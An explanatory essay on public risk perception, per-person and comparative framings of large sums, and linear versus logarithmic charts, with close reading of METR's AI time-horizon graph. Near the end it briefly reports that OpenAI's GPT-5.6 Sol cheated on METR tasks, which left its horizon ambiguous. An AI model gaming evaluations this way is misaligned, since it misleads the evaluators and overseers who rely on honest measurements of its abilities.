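Other polls have the same gap. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. This poll did define "likely" as a chance of at least 61%, but the harm could be anything from job losses to extinction. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans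 were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Expecting a disaster doesn't necessarily make it a political priority. Jain's June 2026 article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents expected extinction but didn't name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The title's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, because a voter may have two more urgent concerns, doubt that politicians can do anything about AI, or have used "likely" without meaning much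 by it.

In Coleman and colleagues' study, the median answer was that extinction would deserve society's highest priority if its chance reached 20%. This comes closer to a numerical limit, but it doesn't measure how much risk people would accept from AI. Someone who wouldn't put a 10% risk of extinction ahead of every other problem might still want governments to forbid a company from creating that risk.

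### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was and how much priority they gave it. The respondents had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at Harvard in March 2026. After a 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after.

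| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average chance, using the midpoint of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

About 61% of participants gave the same probability both times, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to change their estimate, with 60% raising it and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

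The results suggest that people can consider the risk a priority without thinking a catastrophe is probable. Before the talk, 43% of participants put the chance below 40%, but only 7% did not agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. So at least 36% of participants, more than four-fifths of those who put the chance below 40%, must have agreed that it should be.

However, the statement was fairly easy to accept. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", so people did not have to rank it above anything. The typical participant already agreed strongly before the talk, so agreement had little room to rise along with probability estimates. The lowest available answer was "under 5%", so the survey could not distinguish 4% from 1 in 30 million.

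The participants had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they were not typical. In earlier polls, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement on priority. The study also had no control group. Some participants might have changed their answers just from thinking about the question for an hour, or because they felt they should agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. An experiment would need to randomly assign people to hear the talk or not. To learn how people react to small probabilities, it would also need to give different groups different probabilities.

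### Is it a mistake to react the same way to 1% and 10%?

Few people would board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing, and learning that the chance was really 10% wouldn't change their decision. A tenfold difference in extinction risk can also leave a decision unchanged. Suppose a $100 billion program would eliminate the risk of extinction from AI. In a world of eight billion people, the program would cost $1,250 per expected death prevented if the risk is 1%, and $125 if it is 10%. Both are bargains, so a government could reasonably approve the program in either case.

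*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a planner weighs extinction against economic growth from AI. In one version, extinction risk is at most one in a million. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow quickly, because faster growth means there is more to lose. If that is right, whether the risk is 1% or 10% may matter little to whether society should act, though the result depends on how much the planner values the distant future.

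The difference between a 1% and a 10% risk matters much more when acting would require a large sacrifice. Suppose that slowing AI down would delay medical advances, leading to 200 million additional deaths. If it also removed the whole risk, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths at a risk of 1% and 800 million at 10%. Counting only people alive today, slowing down would therefore increase expected deaths at 1% and reduce them at 10%. The size of the risk can also determine how long a pause should last, or whether money should go to AI safety or to preventing pandemics. Someone who reacts identically to 1% and 10% is ignoring information they need for these decisions.

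People can therefore give the same answer at 1% and 10% for very different reasons. Someone with a threshold of 0.1% would act at both probabilities. Someone with Coleman and colleagues' median threshold of 20% would not put extinction first at either. Someone who neglects probability would give the same answer at both, and even at one in a billion. To tell these people apart, researchers would need to test a much wider range of probabilities, and ask how much people would give up as well as whether they would act.

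## Do per-person amounts and familiar comparisons help?

Comparisons with familiar risks can help people tell small probabilities apart, and writers use similar aids for large sums of money. One aid, called rescaling, divides a large total into smaller units, such as dollars per person. Another, called a perspective, briefly compares an unfamiliar number with a familiar one. Both have worked in experiments, though some gains were modest. The experiments covered government budgets, news stories and geology, and none tested an AI budget.

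### Dividing a budget by the population

Saiewitz and Piercey (2020), in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, tested whether voters' support for government spending bills depends on how the cost is presented. When participants saw the total, their support did not depend on whether a bill cost $718 billion or $718 million. When they saw the cost per household, $5,744 or $5.74 (assuming about 125 million households), it did. The per-household amounts are harder to confuse than the totals, which differ by only one letter.

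In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect with differences less extreme than a thousandfold. They registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments, each with about 400 people in the US recruited online.

In one experiment, 392 people rated from 0 to 100 how well a COVID-19 relief package would deal with the pandemic's economic impact. Some read that Congress had passed a $100 billion package, and others read that it had passed a $2 trillion package. Two more groups read about cash payments to individual taxpayers of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller one in both cases, but the $24,000 payment scored about 36 points higher than the $1,200 payment, while the $2 trillion package scored only about 10 points higher than the $100 billion package.

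The payments are not the national totals divided by the population, although *Big Numbers Blur Policy Ambitions* (Kish, 2022), a university press article, calls them a "price-per-person". Divided among 300 million people, the population that Boyce-Jacino and colleagues used in their other experiments, $100 billion is $333 each and $2 trillion is $6,667 each. The payments were only one part of the relief package, and the researchers warn that the two pairs of amounts are not equivalent.

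This experiment therefore can't show that dividing a total helps. People know what $24,000 would do for their own household, and may have doubted that a national package would reach them at all. The amounts thus differed in more than size, which also weakens the researchers' conclusion that the mind compresses large numbers even more than a logarithmic scale does.

The other three experiments did divide the same totals into per-person amounts. In one, 401 people learned the costs of eight government programs, seeing each for three seconds. Half saw the total, such as $3 billion, and half saw the cost per person, such as $10. They then ranked the programs by cost from memory. They were offered a $5 bonus for getting the whole order right, and only 34 people earned it.

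Another 399 people did the same task with a deliberately odd unit, the "capitol dome". One dome was worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the US Capitol's dome, and the programs cost between 1 and 750 domes.

In the last experiment, 399 people each saw eight pairs of programs and chose which program in each pair to fund. One program in each pair cost millions and the other billions. In four of the pairs, both programs had the same purpose and effectiveness grade, so there was little reason to prefer the expensive one.

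| Task | People who saw totals | People who saw smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by cost per person | 17.9 of 28 pairs in the right order | 19.2 |
| Ranking by cost in capitol domes | 18.3 of 28 pairs in the right order | 19.9 |
| Funding choices, cost per person | 62.9% chose the cheaper program | 69.4% |

Someone who ranked the programs at random would get 14 pairs right on average, so even the people who saw smaller units were far from perfect. In the funding task, showing the per-person price changed about one choice in 15. The figures for that task include the four pairs of programs with different purposes and grades, for which picking the more expensive program wasn't necessarily a mistake.

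Giving amounts in capitol domes improved the rankings about as much as giving them in dollars per person. So the benefit does not seem to depend on a familiar unit or on people imagining their own share of the bill. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that people find smaller numbers easier to tell apart.

People who saw totals may have done worse simply because they forgot the number words. They had three seconds to take in prices such as $600 million and $3 billion, and anyone who remembered only the 600 and the 3 would put the two programs in the wrong order. Dividing by people or domes removes the words and so prevents this mistake. Testing a group that saw $600 million and $3,000 million would help to separate the explanations. If that group did as well as the people who saw domes, writers could get the same benefit just by using the same number word throughout.

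Participants did these tasks shortly after seeing the prices, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit lasts. It may not have to last, because writers can give the per-person amount again in each new article. But a reader who has only seen "$10 per person" may be no better at understanding "$3 billion" when it appears alone.

### Comparisons with familiar things

A perspective keeps the original number and adds a sentence to it. Research Live's *BE Bites* quotes examples from a study of news articles: 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the US, one million homeless people is about 12% of the population of Honduras, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-story building.

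Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, had online workers write such sentences for numbers in real articles, using ratios, ranks and changes of unit. They tested the sentences in three randomized experiments with more than 3,200 people. Readers who saw them were substantially better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they hadn't read, and noticing numbers the researchers had altered. The firearms example suggests why, since a reader who remembers "one per person" can reconstruct the 300 million and has reason to doubt an article that says 30 million.

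Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) studied comparisons for the areas and populations of countries and states, such as describing 251,827 square miles as about the size of Texas. They tested several ways of choosing the comparison, such as picking the most accurate one or one that suited the reader's background. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports that people made smaller errors with any of these methods than with no comparison. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023) reports that the benefits lasted up to six weeks. Microsoft has since built such comparisons into Bing, Word and PowerPoint.

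Comparisons don't always make people more accurate, even when people like them. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes tools that restate weights, volumes and other physical measurements in terms of familiar objects. Users rated the tools as helpful, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the users' estimates did not reliably improve. Working out what the comparison meant may have taken too much effort.

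Rounding takes no effort from the reader. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,300 people three snippets from news articles, with numbers either exact or rounded to one digit, so that 41,282 became 40,000. People who saw the rounded numbers were more than 20 percentage points more likely to recall the number correctly, even though an answer had to be within 10% of the exact number, which they had never seen. The largest number in the snippets was under half a million, so the result may not hold for billions. Rounding can also distort changes. For example, rounding the four big technology companies' January forecast of $640 billion to $600 billion makes the later rise look larger than it was.

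Money is harder to compare than area. Nearly everyone in the US has some idea of how big Texas is, but there is no obvious equivalent for $131 million. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* notes that the geographic method doesn't readily extend to dollar amounts. *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?* (2016) describes a computer program that creates comparisons by multiplying familiar facts together. For the $131 million that Real Madrid paid for the soccer player Cristiano Ronaldo, it produces "about the cost to employ everyone in Texas over a lunch period". To make sense of this, a reader needs a rough idea of how many people live in Texas, what they earn and how long they take for lunch. *Beyond Numbers* (2024) uses generative AI, which makes comparisons easy to produce, but they still don't help a reader who doesn't know the familiar quantity.

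### Building up from familiar scales

Geology teachers face this difficulty when they explain that the earth is 4.6 billion years old. Some compare the earth's history to the height of the Eiffel Tower, but Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* that students may not know how tall the tower is. Others use a 24-hour clock, which may lead students to think that geological periods are as evenly spaced as hours.

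Hierarchical alignment is a training method that moves from a familiar scale to an unfamiliar one in steps. Students draw a series of timelines, all one meter long and all ending today. The first covers their own life, the next a human lifespan of 75 years, then American history, recorded history, human evolution, and so on up to the age of the earth. On each new line, they mark where every earlier line would begin. Recorded history takes up less than a millimeter on the line for human evolution, which in turn takes up just over a millimeter on the line for the earth.

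*Dealing with Big Numbers* (Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley, 2016), a laboratory study, found that the exercise improved people's estimates of long times and large distances. The improvement carried over to numbers associated with events and objects.

Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues then tried the exercise in a geology course with 107 students. About half spent an hour and a half on the ten timelines, while the others did a longer version of their usual lab work on rock layers. One month later, the students had to pick the correct timeline of the earth from five options. Those who had done the exercise were less likely to choose a timeline that was wrong by more than two billion years, but no more likely to choose the correct one.

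They were also less easily fooled by a standard diagram that gives a short eon more space than a much longer one, with 48% choosing the misleading answer, compared with 69% of the other students. The groups did not differ when placing plain numbers on a line to 4.6 billion, perhaps because the task was too easy. One of the researchers taught the exercise as a guest, while the usual assistants taught the other students, so some of the benefit may have come from a new and more motivated teacher.

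The researchers also tested a shorter activity, because an hour and a half is a lot of class time. At the start of ten lectures, students looked at a compressed diagram of the earth's history and predicted where the highlighted period would fall on a linear timeline. They answered with a handheld device and then saw the correct position, which took about 30 seconds each time. These students scored higher on the exam than an earlier class that had not done the activity, and they placed numbers more accurately on a line that ran into the billions.

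In a parallel course, the instructor showed students the two timelines side by side without asking for a prediction. Their number-line answers were no better than those of an earlier class, and their exam scores were lower. Resnick and colleagues suspect that these students never worked out how the two timelines fit together. This comparison is weaker than the one with the ten timelines, because the classes were in different semesters and the researchers did not assign students to them at random. Even so, it suggests that showing people a correct picture may do harm. One slide corrected the answers of the Notre Dame students who had misread an odd exponent, but they were missing only one fact.

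A ladder for AI spending could work the same way. Suppose a reader draws a separate one-meter line for each of $1 million, $100 million, $10 billion and $730 billion. On the last line, $10 billion takes up 1.4 centimeters and $100 million about a seventh of a millimeter, while $1 million is too small to see. The geology results suggest the reader would learn more by guessing these lengths first.

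### A billion bacteria on a string

In *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise*, Guay, Chandler and colleagues (2016) describe an exercise they designed for political science classes, which takes less than ten minutes. Each student gets a five-foot string, learns that a billion average bacteria would fit along it side by side, and colors in the part that a million would cover. On average, students colored almost 10% of the string, or about 15 centimeters. The correct answer is 0.1%, or 1.5 millimeters. The instructor then has them fold the string and asks whether 500 of their colored sections would fit on half of it. Finally, the instructor pulls an 83-foot string into the room to show the width of a million human hairs, and explains that a billion would stretch for 16 miles.

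The researchers tested the exercise on 52 students at the University of Richmond. Half of them did it, while the others watched an unrelated video. Both groups became better at placing numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. The exercise group improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students who watched the video may have learned from the test itself. Someone who puts 720 thousand near the right-hand end, and then has to place 800 million, may well notice that the first placement was wrong.

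The exercise had a clearer effect on political judgments. The students read news excerpts about budget cuts, such as a $58 billion cut set against a $1.33 trillion deficit, and rated the cuts' impact. Ratings from students who did the exercise fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the other group's ratings hardly changed. The difference was still there eight weeks later, the longest follow-up of any experiment described here.

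Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, however. All the cuts in the test were smaller than 5%, so students would give lower ratings whether they had become more accurate or had just learned to find every number less impressive. Having them rate some large cuts as well would have shown which had happened. But there is some evidence that the low ratings were more accurate. Before the exercise, 30% of the students who made big errors on the number line called a 5% cut "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10% of the others.

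### When the unit changes people's opinions

If two descriptions of the same amount lead to different opinions, whoever chooses the description has some influence over what people think. Scotto, Reifler and colleagues tested this in *We Spend How Much?* using foreign aid spending, which people are known to misjudge. Americans in one poll thought it took 28% of the federal budget. The true share has been 1% or less for decades, and Americans still greatly overestimate it, according to IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University.

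In 2013, Scotto and colleagues asked 1,990 Americans and 1,010 Britons whether their government spent too little, too much or about the right amount on aid. Some saw no figure, while others saw the amount ($38 billion or £10.4 billion), its share of the budget (1% or 0.7%), or both.

| Figure in the question | Americans who said "too much" | Britons who said "too much" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 62.5% |
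| Amount of money | 63.0% | 69.5% |
| Share of the budget | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Both | 55.8% | 60.2% |

For Americans, "$38 billion" made practically no difference. They may have learned little more from it than that aid costs a lot, which they already believed. The percentage probably had an effect partly because it corrected a false belief, and people who change their minds after learning a fact haven't been manipulated. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Americans who saw both figures knew everything the percentage group knew, yet were 12 points more likely to say "too much". The word "billion" seems to have undone part of the percentage's effect.

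The 0.7% figure in the British results was also misleading, because it was a well-known target for aid as a share of national income, not of the budget. Aid's true share of the budget was closer to 1.6%, so some of the change in British opinion came from a figure that made aid look less than half as large as it was.

Dividing a sum can also make it seem trivial. Hershfield, Shu and Benartzi (2018) worked with the savings app Acorns to offer people a savings program at either $150 a month or the equivalent $5 a day. At $150 a month, three times as many of the highest earners as of the lowest earners joined, but at $5 a day the gap disappeared. INFORMS's *New Research Exposes the Mindset Required to Save Money* (2020) presents this as good news for savers. It may be, but the daily figure doesn't make the program more affordable for a household that can't spare $150 a month.

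The savings experiment doesn't contradict the experiments on government budgets, because it measured how willing people were to accept a single cost, while the budget experiments measured how well people distinguish a cheap program from an expensive one. Per-person amounts such as $10 could make readers better at comparing two programs and also less bothered by the cost of either.

### Putting $730 billion in other terms

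The four big technology companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The table restates that sum in three ways, assuming 340 million US residents, a GDP of $33.5 trillion and the $38 billion of foreign aid in Scotto and colleagues' survey. Nobody in the experiments above saw these restatements.

| Version | Result | What it helps readers judge | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
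| Per US resident | About $2,150 | How the sum compares with others divided in the same way | That residents pay it |
| Share of US GDP | About 2.2% | How large the sum is next to the economy | That all the money stays in the US |
| Next to US foreign aid in 2013 | About 19 times as much | How the sum compares with a budget people argue about | A wildly exaggerated total |

The figure of $2,150 per US resident looks like a tax bill. That comparison was reasonable in the budget experiments, because the public pays for government programs. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for data centers with their own income and borrowed money. Some of the cost may reach the public through higher prices or losses on shares, but the per-resident figure doesn't measure that. The companies also have customers and shareholders worldwide, so there is no particular reason to divide by the US population.

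A writer can easily make the figure look bigger or smaller by changing the unit. It can sound alarming as $8,600 a year for a family of four, or as small as the price of a cup of coffee when given as $5.90 per person per day.

The per-resident figure is most useful next to other per-resident amounts, especially if one total is in millions and another in billions. A $50 million research program would cost 15 cents per resident, and the $7.463 billion that the National Science Foundation received for 2016 would come to $22. Readers can easily see that 15 cents, $22 and $2,150 are very different amounts. The budget experiments support this kind of comparison.

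Giving the spending as a share of GDP doesn't imply that any particular person pays it, and lets readers compare it with railroads and other past booms. But 2.2% sounds small, as 1% did for foreign aid, and readers need to know how large other industries are to see that it isn't. The percentage may also lead readers to think the $730 billion is part of US output, although the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment.

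Foreign aid is a poor yardstick because many people misjudge its size. Someone who thinks that aid takes 28% of the federal budget, and then reads that AI spending is 19 times as large, should conclude that four companies are spending more than five times the entire budget. With the correct share of 1%, the answer is about 19% of the budget at the time of the survey. A writer who uses this comparison also has to state the size of the aid budget, which makes it less useful as a shortcut.

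A neutral unit like the capitol dome would avoid suggesting that the public pays. But the dome is too small, since $730 billion would pay for 36,500 of them, and readers would again have to judge a large number. A 1-gigawatt AI campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates costs $41 billion, works better. The four companies' spending would pay for about 18 of these campuses, and the projected $10.3 trillion for about 250. This comparison needs a caveat that not all of the $730 billion goes to AI, so the companies are not actually building 18 campuses a year.

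## Which charts make large ranges easier to understand?

Writers can also use charts to help readers compare several large figures. They usually choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis, and in experiments with ecological data and COVID-19 statistics, each has misled people about different things. For AI, the best-documented case of a misread chart is a graph by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The evidence that people misread it comes from journalists and METR's researchers.

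### One series on two axes

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years. The table gives its height on a linear chart that runs from 0 to 1,024 and on a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,024, both 20 centimeters tall.

| Year | Value | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | 8 | 0.16 cm | 6 cm |
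| 5 | 32 | 0.6 cm | 10 cm |
| 8 | 256 | 5 cm | 16 cm |
| 9 | 512 | 10 cm | 18 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The linear chart clearly shows that half of all the growth came in the last year, but it confines the first five years to the bottom six millimeters. If growth had stopped between years 2 and 3, hardly anyone would notice, because the curve normally rises by less than a millimeter in that year. On the logarithmic chart, every doubling adds two centimeters, so a year without growth would stand out whenever it came, but the last year's increase of 512 looks no bigger than the first year's increase of 1.

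On a linear scale, the curve also seems to take off around year 8, although nothing special happened then. The apparent turning point depends on where the chart ends. If the chart covered twenty years, the curve would seem to take off around year 18, and year 10's value of 1,024 would be a fifth of a millimeter high.

### Who can read a logarithmic chart?

Even scientists have trouble reading logarithmic graphs. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Respondents saw graphs with either two linear or two logarithmic axes, chosen at random. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic graphs. On one item, the figures were 86% and 9%.

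Menge describes the project in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* and reports no differences by age or career stage. People's confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes. The referee took distances of 1 to 100 meters to be up to 10^100 meters, far larger than the observable universe.

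AI graphs usually have a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, so the coronavirus experiments resemble them more closely. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the country's total COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. According to the researchers' blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. Guessing at random between the two periods would have produced about 50% correct answers. Many people evidently took the flattening curve to mean that fewer people were dying.

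*Is my visualization better than yours* (2023) tested whether each scale suits different questions. The participants were 95 students in Lithuania, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. They saw invented daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, again on one scale or the other.

| Participants and task | Correct, linear | Correct, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
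| Ecologists: overall measure | 93% | 56% |
| US residents: when COVID-19 deaths increased more | 84% | 41% |
| US residents: a similar question about an invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Students: the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Students: when cases increased more | 95% | 42% |
| Students: how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Students: which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

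(The figures for the invented infection follow from Romano and colleagues' regression results.)

Many students read a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis as 500, and studying computer science didn't help them. The point stands for about 316, the square root of 100 × 1,000.

The last row reverses the pattern because its question is about growth rates. The Czech outbreak was growing at a rate similar to Spain's but had started later. Their lines had similar slopes on the logarithmic chart, but on the linear chart the Czech line still looked more like that of Finland's much smaller outbreak. Romano and colleagues asked two reading questions, both about amounts, so their results do not show that linear charts are better in general.

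### Does the axis change forecasts and opinions?

When the Lithuanian students predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. The linear group's error is an example of exponential growth bias.

Romano and colleagues' participants overestimated deaths with both charts. When 39,014 people in the US had died, they predicted what the total would be a week later. The linear group's predictions averaged 63,429 and the logarithmic group's averaged 71,250, but the actual total was 54,256. Romano and colleagues suggest that people used the high number at the top of the logarithmic axis as a starting point. The linear chart may also have been easier to extrapolate from. The logarithmic curve was already flattening, so deaths were no longer growing exponentially, and extending the nearly straight line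 on the linear chart by a week works reasonably well.

The evidence in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) is less clear than the title suggests. Ryan and Evers asked 266 people to predict real case numbers up to ten days ahead, and 403 others to do the same for an invented country. Their preregistered tests found no difference between linear and logarithmic axes in either study. They then changed how they handled extreme answers and analyzed all the predictions together, and this analysis showed larger errors with the logarithmic axis. Their reasons for the change are sensible, but a result that appears only after a change of method deserves less confidence. The direction of the errors was also inconsistent, since the logarithmic axis made overestimates more common in the first study and less common in the second.

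Their next study, with 891 participants, gives firmer evidence about opinions. People who saw logarithmic charts gave lower ratings to the outbreak's growth, its danger and the need for government action, each by less than one point on a seven-point scale. The preprint *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* reports that education weakened these effects but did not remove them.

In early April 2020, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups supported the instruction to stay at home equally strongly and expected it to last equally long. Support was already high, with 54% choosing 10 out of 10, so a graph could not have increased it much. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had firm opinions by then,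 or had already seen both kinds of graph in the news.

Romano and colleagues report effects on policy preferences only after statistical adjustments. Before the adjustments, the two groups hardly differed on closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks. The researchers adjusted for whether people had answered the reading questions correctly, which depended on the chart they saw. Correct answers were normal in the linear group but unusual in the logarithmic group, so the adjusted analysis compares ordinary people in the linear group with people in the logarithmic group who are probably better than average at math. The unadjusted figures are the better guide, and they agree with the Canadian result.

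The design of Ryan and Evers's study may explain why it disagrees with the other two. Its participants rated four countries, including some about which Americans probably had no settled view, and some questions told them to answer based on the graph. The choice of axis probably matters most under those conditions. Someone with no opinion on AI progress who sees a graph of it for the first time may therefore be easier to sway than Canadians in lockdown were, but none of these experiments tested that.

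### What METR's graph measures

METR's graph plots the release dates of AI models against their "time horizons". A 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, describes the graph as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and mentions that MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

To build it, METR hired skilled professionals to do tasks such as debugging code and training small AI models, and recorded how long they took. If several people succeeded at a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Then AI models attempted the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. One way to write the curve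 that METR fits is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's paper, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The table shows where these models would be on linear and logarithmic charts that are 20 centimeters long and end at Opus 4.5. The logarithmic chart starts at one second.

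| Model | Horizon | Height on a linear chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.002 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 3.5 cm | 16.4 cm |
| o3 | Nearly 2 hours | About 8 cm | About 18 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 20 cm | 20 cm |

### Mistakes that come from the axis

On the linear chart, AI progress looks flat for years and then rises steeply. Steady doubling always looks like this on a linear axis, but a reader may conclude that something changed just before the steep part. On the logarithmic chart, steady doubling is a straight line, and a reader who treats the axis as linear will think that models gain the same number of minutes every year.

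Only the logarithmic version makes a real acceleration easy to see, because the line bends. The Star reports that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months but were doubling every three to four by 2026. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, describes growth rising from about threefold to about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The change of slope on the graph is modest, but it has a large effect on forecasts. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, compared with 512 for doubling every four months.

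A logarithmic axis also makes uncertainty look smaller. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The error bar covers 91% of the height of a linear chart that ends at the top of the interval, but only 22% of a logarithmic chart that runs from one second to the same point. In a January 2026 note about the graph's limitations, one of its main authors at METR admits they have no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

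### Mistakes that no axis would prevent

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though many readers think it means that a model can work alone for that long. According to METR's note, models are usually much faster than people when they solve tasks. The horizon also doesn't mean that companies can hand over all tasks shorter than four hours, since a model fails half the tasks at its horizon and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, either.

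The horizon also applies to particular kinds of task, mostly in software and research. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A headline that AI can do "five-hour tasks" omits these differences, and redrawing the graph would not show them.

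The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The graph correctly shows the two steps as the same length, because both multiply human time by ten, but they aren't equally large advances in ability.

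Some critics reject the measurements themselves. The Star quotes the AI researcher Nathan Witkin calling METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". Naam (2026) makes a more specific criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a good reason not to apply the graph to ordinary jobs, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly. They use extrapolated horizons rather than METR's direct measurements, and work inside a company is messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

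The slope of the line is more reliable than any point on it. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Logarithms explain the difference:

log(2.3 × h) = log 2.3 + log h

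If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. With a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 means models reach any given horizon about five months later than the graph shows. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks.

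### The graph in late 2026

By mid-2026, METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating was also a problem. In June, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

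The choice between the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon matters more than the choice of axis. On METR's original trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed that point according to the highest figure, but was almost four doublings short of it according to the lowest.

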